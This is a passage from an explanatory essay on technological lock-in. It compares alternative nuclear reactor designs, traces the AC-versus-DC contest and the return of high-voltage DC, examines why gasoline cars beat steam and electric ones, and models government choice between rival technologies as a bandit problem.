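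The US Atomic Energy Commission also paid for demonstration plants of several types, including alternatives to light water. The sodium-cooled fast reactor is an older idea than the light-water reactor. The Fermi-1 sodium reactor in Michigan had a serious accident, and the gas-cooled reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado had so many operating problems that its owner abandoned it. A defender of Cowan could argue that early light-water reactors also ran badly and that more work would have fixed the rivals' faults. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor gives this argument some support, since after years of trouble it became one of the most reliable types in the mid-1980s.

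However, some of the difficulties come from physics or chemistry, and experience may not remove them. In his review, Lyman compared sodium, gas and molten-salt designs with light water on safety, fuel use, waste, and the risk that someone could divert material for weapons. Sodium burns in air and reacts with water. If it boils in a large fast reactor, the power typically rises, which heats the core further. Designers cannot fully eliminate this effect at commercial scale, so the reactors need extra safety systems.

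High-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which are cooled by helium, have a better claim to be safe. Their fuel consists of tiny coated grains that can hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. But the coating works only if manufacturers make it very precisely, and air or water leaking into the reactor is a greater danger than in a light-water reactor. Lyman also objects that designers leave out the leak-tight containment building that light-water plants have, which may cancel the safety benefit.

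Molten-salt reactors use a hot, corrosive liquid and continuously release radioactive gases that the operator has to trap. Many also need a chemical plant on site to treat the fuel. Lyman concluded that almost none of the designs then under development improved on light-water reactors enough to justify their risks. He made a possible exception for a fast reactor that would breed and burn its own fuel without reprocessing, if developers can make it work.

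Lyman's review doesn't refute Cowan, because it leaves out cost and doesn't assess heavy water, the rival for which Cowan had the best figures. Lyman also judged the designs as they stood after decades in which light water had received most of the orders. His evidence is strongest where a problem comes from the materials themselves, such as sodium's tendency to burn, and weaker where the problem reflects a lack of testing.

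Cowan's cost comparison leaves out a drawback of heavy-water reactors. Lindberg notes that reactors that can be refueled while running, as many heavy-water reactors can, are well suited to making plutonium for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor supplied by Canada. If heavy water had become the world standard, electricity might have been cheaper, but inspectors would have had more such reactors to monitor.

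### What the alternatives have achieved by 2026

Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of operating power reactors and close to nine-tenths of those under construction. Most of the other operating reactors use heavy water, and India is still building reactors of this type. Russia has run a sodium-cooled fast reactor, the BN-600, since 1980 and added a larger one in 2016. Sodium cooling can therefore work with enough state support, but neither reactor has led to widespread orders.

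China has the most important recent results. Its high-temperature gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay, where two small reactors drive one turbine of about 200 megawatts, began commercial operation in December 2023. In tests that year, operators cut off the active cooling, and both reactors cooled down naturally. A conventional light-water reactor could not match this demonstration of safety. The tests did not cover the leaks of air or water that concern Lyman. Construction started in 2012 and took about four years longer than planned.

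In 2024 the Chinese government approved a project at Xuwei that combines two large pressurised-water reactors with one gas-cooled reactor to supply steam to a chemical complex. Lyman had dismissed industrial heat as a minor benefit because potential customers showed little interest. Xuwei is a counterexample, and it fits Lindberg's suggestion that a rival to light-water reactors could start in a niche market. But China still relies on light-water reactors for most of its new nuclear electricity.

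China's experimental molten-salt reactor in Gansu province reached its full power of 2 megawatts of heat in 2024. In 2025 its operators reported that they had converted thorium into uranium fuel inside it. The reactor is smaller than a molten-salt experiment the United States ran in the 1960s, and it has not yet shown that the design can run for decades at commercial scale without serious corrosion.

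American projects have moved more slowly. In 2020 the Department of Energy chose two designs to demonstrate by 2027. These were TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor, and X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor. Neither has started up. Both need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and Russia had been the only commercial supplier. TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years for this reason, then began work at its Wyoming site in 2024. Lyman had warned that even one small reactor could use a few tons of the fuel a year, while a pilot plant in Ohio would make only 900 kilograms.

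Lock-in is partly responsible for these delays, since the world's fuel factories serve light-water reactors. Lindberg argues that regulation also contributes, because it developed around light water and makes other types harder to license. A new reactor type therefore faces costs today that it would not have faced in 1955, so its slow progress is not a fair test of how it would have done then. The problems at Fermi-1 and on *Seawolf* are better evidence, because they date from before light water was entrenched.

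The record suggests that sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors lost out because they were harder to develop, rather than because an opportunity was missed. The Shidao Bay plant makes this less certain for gas-cooled reactors, which may have deserved more investment than they got. Cowan's case is strongest for heavy-water reactors, which worked well from early on and needed no enriched uranium. Even if heavy water would have been cheaper, the loss was probably second-degree, because a careful buyer in the 1950s could not have known from the available estimates which type to prefer.

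## Why did alternating current win, and why has direct current returned?

Reactor buyers in the 1950s had little evidence about which type would be cheapest, whereas companies buying electrical equipment in the 1880s had a clearer technical reason to prefer one variant. Direct current (DC) flows in one direction, while alternating current (AC) reverses many times a second. Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied DC, but at the time only AC could travel far at a reasonable cost. AC became the standard for large networks, though DC stayed in use in city centres for decades. Engineers now choose DC again for undersea cables, very long lines and some data centres.

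### Why voltage matters

The power a wire delivers is the voltage multiplied by the current. The power it wastes as heat is the wire's resistance multiplied by the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss.

Suppose a station sends 11 kilowatts at 110 volts through wires with a total resistance of 0.1 ohms. The current is 100 amperes, and the wires waste 1,000 watts, about 9 percent of the power. At 1,100 volts the current is 10 amperes, and the same wires waste 10 watts. The station could instead use a hundredth of the copper and still waste only 1,000 watts.

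Low-voltage power becomes much more expensive to deliver as distance increases. A line twice as long has twice the resistance, so a supplier needs wire with twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same, and therefore four times as much copper. Edison chose 110 volts because higher voltages made his bulbs unsteady and shocks more dangerous. At that voltage he could not economically supply customers more than about a mile away. He later added a third wire, which let him send power at 220 volts while each lamp still received 110, but this extended the range only to a few miles.

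AC allows a company to transmit power at one voltage and deliver it to customers at another. The voltage is changed by a transformer, which consists of two coils of wire placed close together. A changing current in the first coil induces a voltage in the second, and if the second has ten times as many turns, its voltage is ten times as high. A steady current induces no voltage, so a transformer can't work with DC. The Swiss engineer René Thury reached high DC voltages by connecting generators in series, but his method needed rotating machinery at both ends of the line. A transformer has no moving parts, and in the 1880s nothing comparable existed for DC.

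### From Pearl Street to Niagara

Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York's financial district in September 1882. He expected electric lighting to struggle against gas, and chose a business district partly because he hoped to sell power for motors too. Central stations spread slowly at first. Corbel (2005), in *Edison contre Westinghouse*, counts only 18 at the end of 1884, compared with 378 installations where customers had their own generators.

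George Westinghouse, who had made his fortune in railway safety equipment, took an interest in AC in 1885. He bought and improved a transformer design, and supplied his first customer, a shop in Buffalo, in November 1886. By the end of 1887 Edison had 121 stations built or on order, but Westinghouse already had orders for 68 AC stations and Thomson-Houston had orders for another 22. Edison's system also used more copper, so a rise in the price of copper hurt him, though the problem eased in 1889.

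The AC system still lacked a meter and a good motor. Westinghouse began installing meters in 1888. That May, Nikola Tesla presented an AC motor to American electrical engineers, and Westinghouse bought his patents. Tesla's induction motor used polyphase current, meaning two or more alternating currents that peak at different moments. Together they produce a rotating magnetic field, which turns the motor's shaft. The motor needed no commutator, the rotating switch that wears out in a DC motor. Engineers took several years to make the motor practical, but Edison could no longer argue that AC would be useful only for lighting.

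Edison concentrated on the danger of AC. In February 1888 he issued an 84-page pamphlet called *Warning!*, and he supported public experiments in which the engineer Harold Brown killed animals with AC. Edison's side also worked to have New York use a Westinghouse AC machine for the first electric chair. Edison wanted a legal limit on voltage. Many towns lit their streets with arc lamps, which also ran at high voltage, so a limit would have harmed the lamps' suppliers as well as Westinghouse. At the end of 1889, Virginia became the first state to reject Edison's proposal.

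Corbel thinks that a ban in even a few states could have given Edison captive customers and a lasting advantage. Britain is a partial test of this. Strict safety rules held back AC there, and London's boroughs kept their own small stations rather than buy from the large one that Sebastian Ferranti built at Deptford to transmit at 10,000 volts. Britain still built an AC national grid later. Regulation could evidently delay AC for many years, but the British case suggests that it could not have stopped AC permanently.

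Two events in 1891 and 1892 might have changed the contest between the companies. Westinghouse almost lost control of his firm in a financial crisis, and the courts upheld Edison's patent on the light bulb. But Thomson-Houston was also selling AC, having agreed to pay Westinghouse a royalty, so AC did not depend on the survival of Westinghouse's business. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, against Edison's wishes, to form General Electric, which sold both AC and DC equipment. After that, neither of the two big manufacturers had a reason to defend DC against AC.

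Corbel cites a trade journal that counted nearly 1,000 AC stations in February 1892 and just over 200 Edison stations. He concludes that AC had become the standard before Tesla's complete system was working. The count overstates AC's progress, because AC stations could serve small places with scattered customers, while DC stations supplied the dense and profitable city centres. Other contemporary trade figures suggest that AC had little effect on commercial supply until the late 1890s.

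The power station at Niagara Falls removed any doubt about long-distance transmission. Its 5,000-horsepower generators began supplying nearby customers in August 1895 (Belfield 1981, *Technology Transfer and Turbulence*). In late 1896 the company opened a 22-mile line to Buffalo at 11,000 volts. Sending the same power through the same wires at Edison's 110 volts would have lost 10,000 times as much power, more than the station could have sent.

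### How the rotary converter joined the two systems

Many of Niagara's customers wanted DC. Trams, lifts and much factory machinery ran on it because early induction motors were hard to start under a heavy load and gave less control over speed. City companies had also buried DC cables under the streets. These companies could get cheaper power from a large AC station, but only if they and their customers replaced equipment that still worked.

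The rotary converter solved this problem. It was a single spinning machine that took in AC through sliding contacts and delivered DC through a commutator. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), the French version of a 1988 paper, calls it a "gateway technology", one that connects otherwise incompatible parts of a system. They argue that it strongly influenced the spread of AC and the decline of DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

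With converters, a company could build one large AC station outside the city and send its power at high voltage to the old DC stations. It could then replace the generators at each old station with a converter and leave the street cables and customers' motors in place. The company could change over one district at a time, unlike the southern railroads, which had to change their gauge together, so converters greatly reduced its switching costs.

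Belfield's account of Niagara supports David and Bunn. The engineers there chose a frequency of 25 cycles a second because lamps flickered at lower frequencies and rotary converters, which turn AC into DC, ran well at 25. They therefore designed the most famous AC station of its day partly to supply DC. Mixed AC and DC networks like this were the dominant form of electricity supply in the early years of the twentieth century.

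The converter also allowed DC to survive for a very long time, because a gateway that makes it cheaper to join a new network also makes it less urgent to leave the old one. According to ETHW's history *AC vs. DC*, small cities converted their DC districts to AC quickly, but the last DC customer in Manhattan kept the service until 2007, and a few in San Francisco had it into the 2010s.

The rotary converter was a narrow gateway, linking two particular systems. Egyedi and Spirco (2011), in *Standards in transitions*, contrast such devices with broader gateways, standards that any number of systems can use. Their main example is the shipping container, which can move between ships, trains and lorries because all of them are built for the same container dimensions. In 1990 only 1.6 percent of the world's dry-cargo containers did not match the standard heights and lengths.

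### How much was chance?

The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* holds that physics and economics doomed DC from the start. This is convincing for long-distance transmission, where DC had no practical equivalent of the transformer, but less so for city centres, where customers lived close together and DC motors were better for many jobs. Engineers also kept improving both systems, which narrowed the gap between them.

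David and Bunn credit much of AC's success to a piece of engineering, the converter, so their argument leaves less to chance than David's account of the typewriter keyboard. When the converter arrived could still have mattered. If it had come ten years later, city companies would have had to choose between keeping isolated DC networks and replacing them at great expense, and some would probably have put more money into DC in the meantime. But a company that wanted power from a distant waterfall would still have needed AC.

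AC also did not depend on one inventor. The Schenectady Digital History Archive notes that the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris independently invented an induction motor at about the same time as Tesla. When two people independently make the same invention, an accident to either of them is unlikely to change the outcome. The contest between AC and DC is therefore weak evidence for contingency. AC would very probably have won long-distance transmission in any case, and history mainly affected how fast it spread and how much DC remained.

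History had more influence over details such as frequency. Niagara's 25 cycles a second did not become the general standard, and today some countries use 50 and others 60. Both work well, but grids with different frequencies can't be connected directly.

### How direct current came back

Long DC lines became practical once engineers could combine them with AC equipment. A transformer raises the voltage of the AC, a converter turns it into DC for transmission, and a second converter turns it back into AC at the other end. Rotary converters could not handle the necessary voltages, so in the 1930s engineers developed the mercury-arc valve, which could. Current crosses the mercury vapour inside the valve in only one direction, and a control electrode sets when it starts. A group of valves that switch on in the right order can convert AC to DC or DC to AC.

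The first fully commercial link of this type opened in Sweden in 1954. It carried 20 megawatts at 100,000 volts through a 98-kilometre undersea cable from the mainland to the island of Gotland. In 1970 its operators added thyristors, silicon switches that do the same job as mercury valves, and raised its capacity to 30 megawatts. Silicon switches have since replaced mercury valves altogether.

Undersea cables suit DC because a cable's conductor and its outer metal layer store charge, an effect called capacitance. With AC, the cable has to charge and discharge in every cycle, which takes up part of the current it can carry. This charging current grows with the cable's length, until it leaves no room for useful power. A DC cable charges once, when the operator switches it on.

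Overhead lines have much less capacitance, but DC still saves money on them because it needs fewer conductors and loses less power. The savings grow with distance, while the converter stations cost the same however long the line is. For example, if the stations add $300 million and DC saves $500,000 per kilometre, DC becomes cheaper beyond 600 kilometres. Engineers commonly put the break-even distance at 600 to 800 kilometres for overhead lines and 50 to 100 kilometres for undersea cables.

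High-voltage DC is now a large industry. One converter can handle 2,000 megawatts, a hundred times the capacity of the first Gotland link. The most powerful line, from Changji to Guquan in China, has been in service since 2019 and can carry 12,000 megawatts over about 3,300 kilometres at 1.1 million volts. DC links also connect grids that run at 50 cycles a second to grids that run at 60. DC now serves as a gateway between AC networks, much as the rotary converter once connected AC stations to DC customers.

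### Direct current in buildings and data centres

At the other end of the network, most electronic devices run on DC, and every laptop or phone charger is a small converter (CleanTechnica, 2025). Solar panels and batteries also supply DC, so power from a rooftop panel may change to AC and back before it reaches a computer in the same building. *Edison's Final Revenge* (Schneider, 2008) predicted that local DC distribution would return.

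Data centres have the most to gain, since nearly all their equipment uses DC and each conversion wastes some power. They also face Edison's problem with copper. In May 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to distribute power at 800 volts DC in data centres from 2027, for computer racks that may each draw a megawatt. A megawatt requires about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, a common supply voltage within racks, but only 1,250 at 800 volts, which would waste less than a two-hundredth as much power in the same conductors. Edison had no cheap way to step such a voltage down for each device, but semiconductor converters now do it routinely.

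Ordinary buildings have less reason to switch to DC. According to Scientific American, DC sockets pose a safety problem because current can arc through the air when someone unplugs a running device. AC voltage falls to zero many times a second, which helps put out the spark, while DC voltage stays nearly constant. The industry group EMerge was working on plugs and wiring rules for buildings that use both AC and DC.

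DC therefore returned where better converters solved its old problem and where users had a particular need for it. It did not have to displace AC everywhere, whereas Betamax would have had to displace VHS to keep its film rentals. But a converter helps only when a machine can translate between the variants. No such device can retrain a QWERTY typist or let a light-water reactor run on natural uranium.

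Users still have to pay for converters and the power they waste, as households do with phone chargers. If this counts as a loss from the choice of AC, it is a second-degree one, because nobody in the 1890s could have foreseen homes full of electronics. It is also small for each household compared with the cost of new wiring, sockets and appliances.

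## Could steam or electric cars have prevailed over gasoline?

Alternating current had an advantage over long distances that an early accident could hardly have reversed. No type of car had such a clear advantage in 1900, when the US census first counted the industry's output. American makers had built 4,192 cars, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on batteries and 936 on gasoline. *Coda* (2024) observes that historians who see these figures are tempted to imagine a very different century. By 1914, according to Gizmodo, about 99 percent of the 568,000 cars built in the United States had internal combustion engines.

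The American figures make the contest look closer than it was. Foreman-Peck, in *‘Technological Lock-in’ and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, points out that France built about 5,800 cars in 1900, more than the United States, and that most of them had combustion engines. In Britain, according to a 1902 estimate, at least nine in ten cars on the road had combustion engines. Steam ranked first in the United States almost entirely because of one company, Locomobile. It made 1,600 steam cars in 1900, according to Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?*

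### How the three types compared

A steam car burned gasoline or kerosene under a boiler, and the steam drove the engine. It needed no gearbox and was simple to build. A gasoline engine got more work out of the same fuel but was more complicated. An electric car ran on heavy lead-acid batteries and was quiet, clean and easy to drive.

| | Steam | Electric | Gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 40–50 miles on a tank of water, unless the car reused its steam | About 16 miles on a charge in the late 1890s | Drivers could carry spare fuel |
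| Refuelling | Minutes, but with a lot of water | Hours, and only where there was electricity | Minutes |
| Starting | The driver first had to heat the boiler | Immediate | The driver turned a heavy crank by hand |
| Weight with load, British trial of 1902 | About 775 kg | Heavy for its size (not in this group) | About 795 kg |
| Average US value, 1900 | $682 | $1,822 | $938 |
| Upkeep | Simple engine, high fuel use | New batteries at least every two years, heavy tyre wear | Complicated engine, low fuel use |

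Steam cars scored nearly as well as gasoline cars in that trial, a 650-mile test of reliability. Among cars costing £150 to £300, the six steamers averaged 2,696 marks and the four gasoline cars 2,796. One Locomobile's low score accounts for most of the gap. But the steamers used about twice as much fuel, averaging 18 miles to the gallon while the gasoline cars averaged 35.5.

The average range of electric cars had improved to about 90 miles by the 1910s, according to Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) reports that gasoline cars could go about as far on a tank. But a driver who ran out of gasoline could refill from a can, while a driver with a flat battery had to find electricity and wait. Electric cars were also expensive to run. A British estimate from 1900, cited by Foreman-Peck, put the cost about 80 percent above that of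 a small gasoline car, though it assumed fewer miles a year for the electric car. Including the electric car's depreciation would have widened the gap.

Foreman-Peck thinks gasoline engines were improving fastest. In French road races, the average speed of the finishers rose from 11.8 miles an hour in 1895 to 30.8 in 1900. Only two steam cars finished any of these races. One came last in 1895 and the other was the fastest in 1897, so steam cars could be fast but had not shown much reliability.

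### What happened to the steam car

Arthur and Cowan both cite a 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, as an accident that supposedly ended the use of steam cars. The outbreak closed public horse troughs in the United States, and steam cars depended on those troughs for water. Sports Illustrated (1975) describes drivers carrying a hose to fill up from them every 40 or 50 miles.

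The dates rule out this explanation, since gasoline had almost the whole market by 1914. The number of new American steam-car makers had fallen from 34 in 1901 to 6 in 1904. The White company had also solved the water problem long before the outbreak by fitting its cars with condensers, which turn used steam back into water. In an American trial in 1902, White's steamers used 6 to 10 gallons of water per hundred miles, compared with about 80 to 115 for the other makes. The closed troughs may have hurt the few firms still selling cars without condensers, but White had stopped making steam cars by 1911, according to Daily Kos' *Museums 201 Early Steam and Electric Cars Photo Diary*.

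Henry Ford's Model T, which he began producing in large batches in 1908, also came too late to decide the contest. Foreman-Peck says that all but 300 of the 21,692 cars built in the United States in 1904 had combustion engines. His figure for combustion cars seems too high, because *Automobile Industry*, a newspaper report on the 1905 census, lists 1,425 electric cars alone. By that count, gasoline cars made up at most 93 percent of the total, but even a somewhat lower share would have been a commanding lead.

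Another explanation is that the Stanley brothers, the best-known makers of steam cars, refused to produce in volume. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 1917 they made about 500 cars and charged $2,550 for a four-passenger model, while Ford made more than 600,000 and charged $360 for a five-passenger one. The brothers' choice surely kept their firm small. But Locomobile, which bought the Stanleys' first design, had already produced steam cars in volume. It was the country's best-selling make from 1899 to 1901, and then switched to gasoline. Nobody tried to build steam cars on Ford's scale, so a cheap one might have kept part of the market. Its makers would have had to win over a public that had read about exploding boilers on boats and trains for nearly a century.

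Foreman-Peck uses the price of fuel to explain why steam cars were more popular in the United States than in Europe. Gasoline cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon in the United States between 1899 and 1910, and perhaps twice as much in Europe, so Americans could better afford a cheap car that burned a lot of it. By his figures, steamers averaged 8.4 miles to the gallon in the American trial and gasoline cars 16.1. Over 3,000 miles a year, a steamer would therefore have burned roughly 170 gallons more, costing about $20. The average steam car was $256 cheaper to buy, so the extra fuel would have taken more than 12 years to cancel that saving. At European prices and 6,000 miles a year, it would have taken about three years. Fuel costs therefore help to explain why Europeans avoided steam, but they don't explain why Americans dropped it within a few years. The rapid improvement of gasoline engines and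 the inconvenience of boilers explain that better.

Foreman-Peck also argues that chance can't have been decisive, because the United States, Britain, France and Germany all ended up with gasoline. If steam had had an even chance in each country, it would have lost in all four only about 6 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the countries were independent, but they were not. American firms imported and copied European cars, and in 1905 Ford studied a part from a crashed French car to learn why its steel was so strong. Still, a cattle disease in America cannot explain why drivers in France and Britain also ended up with gasoline cars.

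### Electric cabs and the limits of the battery

Electric cars lasted longer than steam cars in American cities. In *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), the historian David Kirsch argues that they failed because of the business system around them, not because the vehicle was hopeless. His main case is the Electric Vehicle Company, which grew out of a cab service that opened in New York in 1897. The company rented out its vehicles instead of selling them, so customers never had to look after a battery. At its Broadway depot, hydraulic lifts raised the cabs and mechanical arms pulled out the batteries, so a cab could go back to work with a fresh set.

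Many people in the industry expected electric vehicles to succeed. Albert Pope, a bicycle manufacturer, doubted that anyone would "sit over an explosion". His firm built 500 electric carriages and 40 gasoline ones in two years, according to Clemson University's *The Automobile*. It also supplied the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran fleets of electric cabs. But that company's financiers expanded into other cities faster than its managers could handle, and it went bankrupt in 1907. Kirsch thinks a better-run service could have kept electric vehicles in the cities while gasoline cars served the countryside.

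The main objection to Kirsch is the weight of the battery. A lead-acid battery of the time stored perhaps 20 watt-hours per kilogram, while gasoline holds about 12,000. An engine that turned only a tenth of this into motion would have got 1,200 watt-hours from each kilogram, 60 times as much as the battery could supply. Good management could not have closed that gap, but it could have made it matter less, since a city cab travels short distances and returns to a depot.

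Electric cabs also did poorly in London, which suggests that they had problems beyond the American company's mismanagement and finances. The London Electric Cab Company began operating in 1898 and closed the following year, and a second firm with a central charging station tried again in 1903. However, electricity was unusually expensive in London, so the comparison is imperfect.

Private buyers in New York kept choosing electric cars until about 1914. Foreman-Peck attributes this partly to the bad roads outside the city, which few cars could manage, and partly to the number of women drivers. Then the electric starter replaced the hand crank on gasoline cars, and roads improved. This gave a household with one car good reason to choose gasoline, since a gasoline car could also be driven outside the city. The battery's limits kept electric cars from taking the whole market, and eventually made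 it hard for them to keep the city market that suited them.

### Would an earlier grid have changed the outcome?

The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, put more weight on the slow spread of electricity. They assembled a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models built in the United States between 1895 and 1942. They describe it as a complete enumeration rather than a sample.

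Taalbi and Nielsen first compared prices. Electric cars cost more on average, mainly because their makers aimed at wealthy customers. After adjusting for performance and other features, they found that electric and gasoline cars cost about the same. They then modelled each maker's choice of technology statistically, using the cars' specifications and local data on roads, gasoline and electricity. This let them estimate how much more likely a maker was to choose electric drive where the electricity supply was better, with the other measured conditions held constant. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved city streets also favoured electric cars, because their heavy batteries made them hard to drive on poor roads.

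Taalbi and Nielsen also used the models to simulate what would have happened if America in 1902 had already had the level of electrification it reached in 1917 or 1922. In both simulations electric cars gained the advantage, especially in metropolitan areas. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that if the grid had developed 20 years earlier, electric cars might have taken 68 to 79 percent of the market and carbon dioxide emissions per car might have been 60 percent lower. In *Scientific American*, Taalbi and Nielsen say the most plausible outcome was a dual system like the one Kirsch suggested.

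A simulation of this kind assumes that the patterns in the data would also hold in the imagined world, and it can't show that electricity caused them. Places with early electricity were also mostly towns, where people made short trips and had more money. Foreman-Peck adds that makers of electric cars chose cities on plains, such as Chicago and Cleveland, because their cars climbed hills badly, a problem that an earlier grid would not have fixed. The database also lists models rather than individual buyers, and nobody has observed the grid of 1922 together with the batteries of 1902.

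European figures give some independent support. Berlin used about five times as much electricity per head as London in 1905, and 13 percent of the German firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose electric drive, compared with 6 percent in Britain. But 85 percent of the German firms chose combustion engines. Cheap power seems to have attracted firms to electric cars without being enough to make them dominant, at least at the level of electricity use Germany had reached.

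Even if the simulation is right, it doesn't show that gasoline won by a small accident. Bringing the grid forward by 15 or 20 years would have required enormous investment. Most American households still had no electricity or a substandard supply in the early 1930s, because private utilities could not profit from serving them, and rural areas had to wait for federal loans under the New Deal. The study therefore gives more support to the view that infrastructure shaped the outcome than to the view that luck did. Its emissions estimate points to a second-degree loss, since no car buyer in 1902 could have been expected to foresee climate change. Taalbi accepts in *Electric cars were once marketed as 'women's cars'* (2025) that historians still have no consensus on why gasoline won.

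### How the gasoline car entrenched itself

After gasoline cars prevailed, car sales rose from 63,500 in 1908 to 1.5 million in 1916, while the average value of a car fell from about $2,100 to about $600, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online*. Gasoline cars now received almost all the gains from economies of scale and learning by doing.

The first drivers bought gasoline in cans from general stores, so gasoline cars could spread before there were filling stations. As the cars became common, opening stations along the roads became profitable, and the stations made gasoline cars easier to own. Mechanics learned to repair the engine that most of their customers had. From 1916, federal money for roads made longer journeys practical, which suited cars that could refuel along the way. The electric car's supporters were slower to build a charging network.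 Rhodes (2014), in *Tesla vs. Model T*, notes that they published a standard for charging plugs only in February 1914, when electric cars had already lost nearly all their market share.

*Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) argues that the equipment for supplying different fuels overlaps so little that running several systems side by side would be much more expensive than running one, which pushes the market towards a single winner.

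Taalbi and Nielsen infer lock-in from American carmakers' failure to return to electric drive when the grid spread, but the lack of a much better battery would also explain it. In Britain, electric vehicles did become more common when the national grid made power cheaper in the 1930s, but mainly as milk floats and other urban delivery vans. These made short rounds and could charge at a depot, so they didn't need a better battery or a public charging network.

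### How electric cars came back

Makers of other products paid for much of the development of the battery that electric cars had lacked. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras, and demand from laptops and phones then drove further improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells of the kind used in laptops. By then nearly every home in rich countries had electricity, so many owners could charge their cars at home without waiting for a public charging network. Plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that charges from a socket, also work as a gateway between the two systems, because their drivers can still use filling stations.

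Public charging nevertheless affects electric car sales. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) tracked sales in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017 and compared places that got their first chargers with similar places that had none. The first chargers raised sales, and MIT CEEPR reports that the effect lasted and grew. Spreading chargers over more locations raised sales more than adding plugs at existing ones, which fits drivers' fear of running out of power. This is stronger evidence that infrastructure matters than a simulation of 1902, though the cars in the study had far better batteries.

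Governments also paid people to switch and put pressure on manufacturers. Norway exempted electric cars from its purchase tax, and about 97 percent of new cars sold there in 2025 were electric, according to the International Energy Agency's annual review, *Global EV Outlook 2026*. European sales rose by more than 30 percent that year after the European Union tightened its emission standards. Where governments withdrew their support, sales fell. The United States ended its tax credits after September 2025, and sales in the last quarter were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because some buyers had rushed to beat the deadline. In New Zealand, sales fell by 70 percent in 2024 after the government ended a discount.

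Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 25 percent of new car sales worldwide in 2025, or more than 20 million cars. Battery-only cars were 65 percent of these, or about 16 percent of all new cars. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) forecasts a share of 29 percent for 2026, helped by high fuel prices after war broke out in the Middle East. For China, Global Times' *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) gives a share of 64.3 percent in October 2026, which also counts the few fuel-cell vehicles.

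Cars last for many years, so the mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly than the mix of new cars sold. Only about 5 percent of the world's cars were electric in 2025. Even if electric cars reach around half of new sales in 2035, as in IEA scenarios, filling stations and mechanics would still have hundreds of millions of combustion cars to serve.

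## How well have governments chosen among rival variants?

Governments that subsidised electric cars after 2010 backed a variant whose key component, the lithium-ion battery, already worked well in laptops. A government that wants to decide which variant becomes standard usually has to act much earlier, when there are few users and a little support is enough, but nobody yet knows how good the variants will become.

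### Why even an ideal planner can drop the better variant

Choosing repeatedly between options of unknown quality is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by putting money into it. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a central authority that faces this problem when choosing between technologies. In the model, central control can raise the expected value of the outcome, but one technology, not necessarily the best, still comes to dominate.

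Suppose a government will order three power stations, one after another. Reactor type B is familiar and brings a benefit of 55 per station. Type A is new, and each station of this type is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The chance that a type A station works is 80 percent if the design is good and 20 percent if it is poor. The government considers a good and a poor design equally likely, so it expects a benefit of 50 from the first type A station.

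A government that needed only one station would choose B. But if it needs three, a trial of A would help it choose the later orders. If the trial succeeds, the chance that A is good rises to 80 percent, and another A station has an expected benefit of 68. If it fails, the chance falls to 20 percent and the expected benefit to 32. The best plan is to try A first, reorder it if it works, and switch to B if it fails. This plan yields about 174 on average, compared with 165 from ordering B three times. Yet even if A is the good design, there is a 20 percent chance that the trial fails and the government drops A.

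A longer series of orders doesn't remove this risk. Suppose the orders never end and the government gives each one 10 percent less weight than the one before. It should abandon A as soon as failures outnumber successes, and a good design has a 25 percent chance of reaching that point eventually. If the government discounts each order by only 5 percent, it should wait until failures are two ahead, which reduces the chance to about 6 percent. Keeping a poor design is an easier mistake to correct than abandoning a good one, because every new station adds evidence against the poor design, while an abandoned design produces no more evidence.

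The example also shows what a government can do better than a market. Three separate buyers, each needing one station, would all choose B, because the first buyer would lose 5 on average by trying A, while the other two would get the information for free. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 would persuade the first buyer to try A, and the three together would gain about 9 before counting the cost of the subsidy. If a company owned A, it might pay for the trial itself, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, but only if it could earn the money back.

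A government can also run several trials at once. If the type A design were good, two trial stations would both fail only 4 percent of the time. Parallel trials cost more, but they produce evidence before one variant gains a lead in experience.

### Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor

In May 1965 Fred Lee, Britain's Minister of Power, told Parliament that the country had "hit the jackpot" with the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). The state-run Atomic Energy Authority had developed it from the country's earlier gas-graphite reactors, using enriched fuel in steel cladding that could withstand higher temperatures. The first station, Dungeness B in Kent, was supposed to be running in 1970. It started up in December 1982, and its construction cost, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled.

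The AGR appeared to win a fair contest. The government had told the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that generated power for England and Wales, to invite bids for AGRs and American light-water reactors and choose on commercial grounds. According to *Going Critical* (Patterson, 1985), a hostile history of the British nuclear industry, the CEGB estimated that the winning AGR would produce electricity for 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.489 for the best American bid, a boiling-water reactor.

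Almost all of this 7 percent gap came from the assumption that the AGR could refuel while running. The American boiling-water reactor had to shut down to refuel, so the CEGB added about 6.5 percent to its cost. When Patterson wrote, no commercial AGR had refuelled a whole core while running. The bids were also for reactors about 20 times as powerful as the only AGR in operation, a pilot plant of about 30 megawatts, so nobody could predict the cost of such a reactor to within a few percent.

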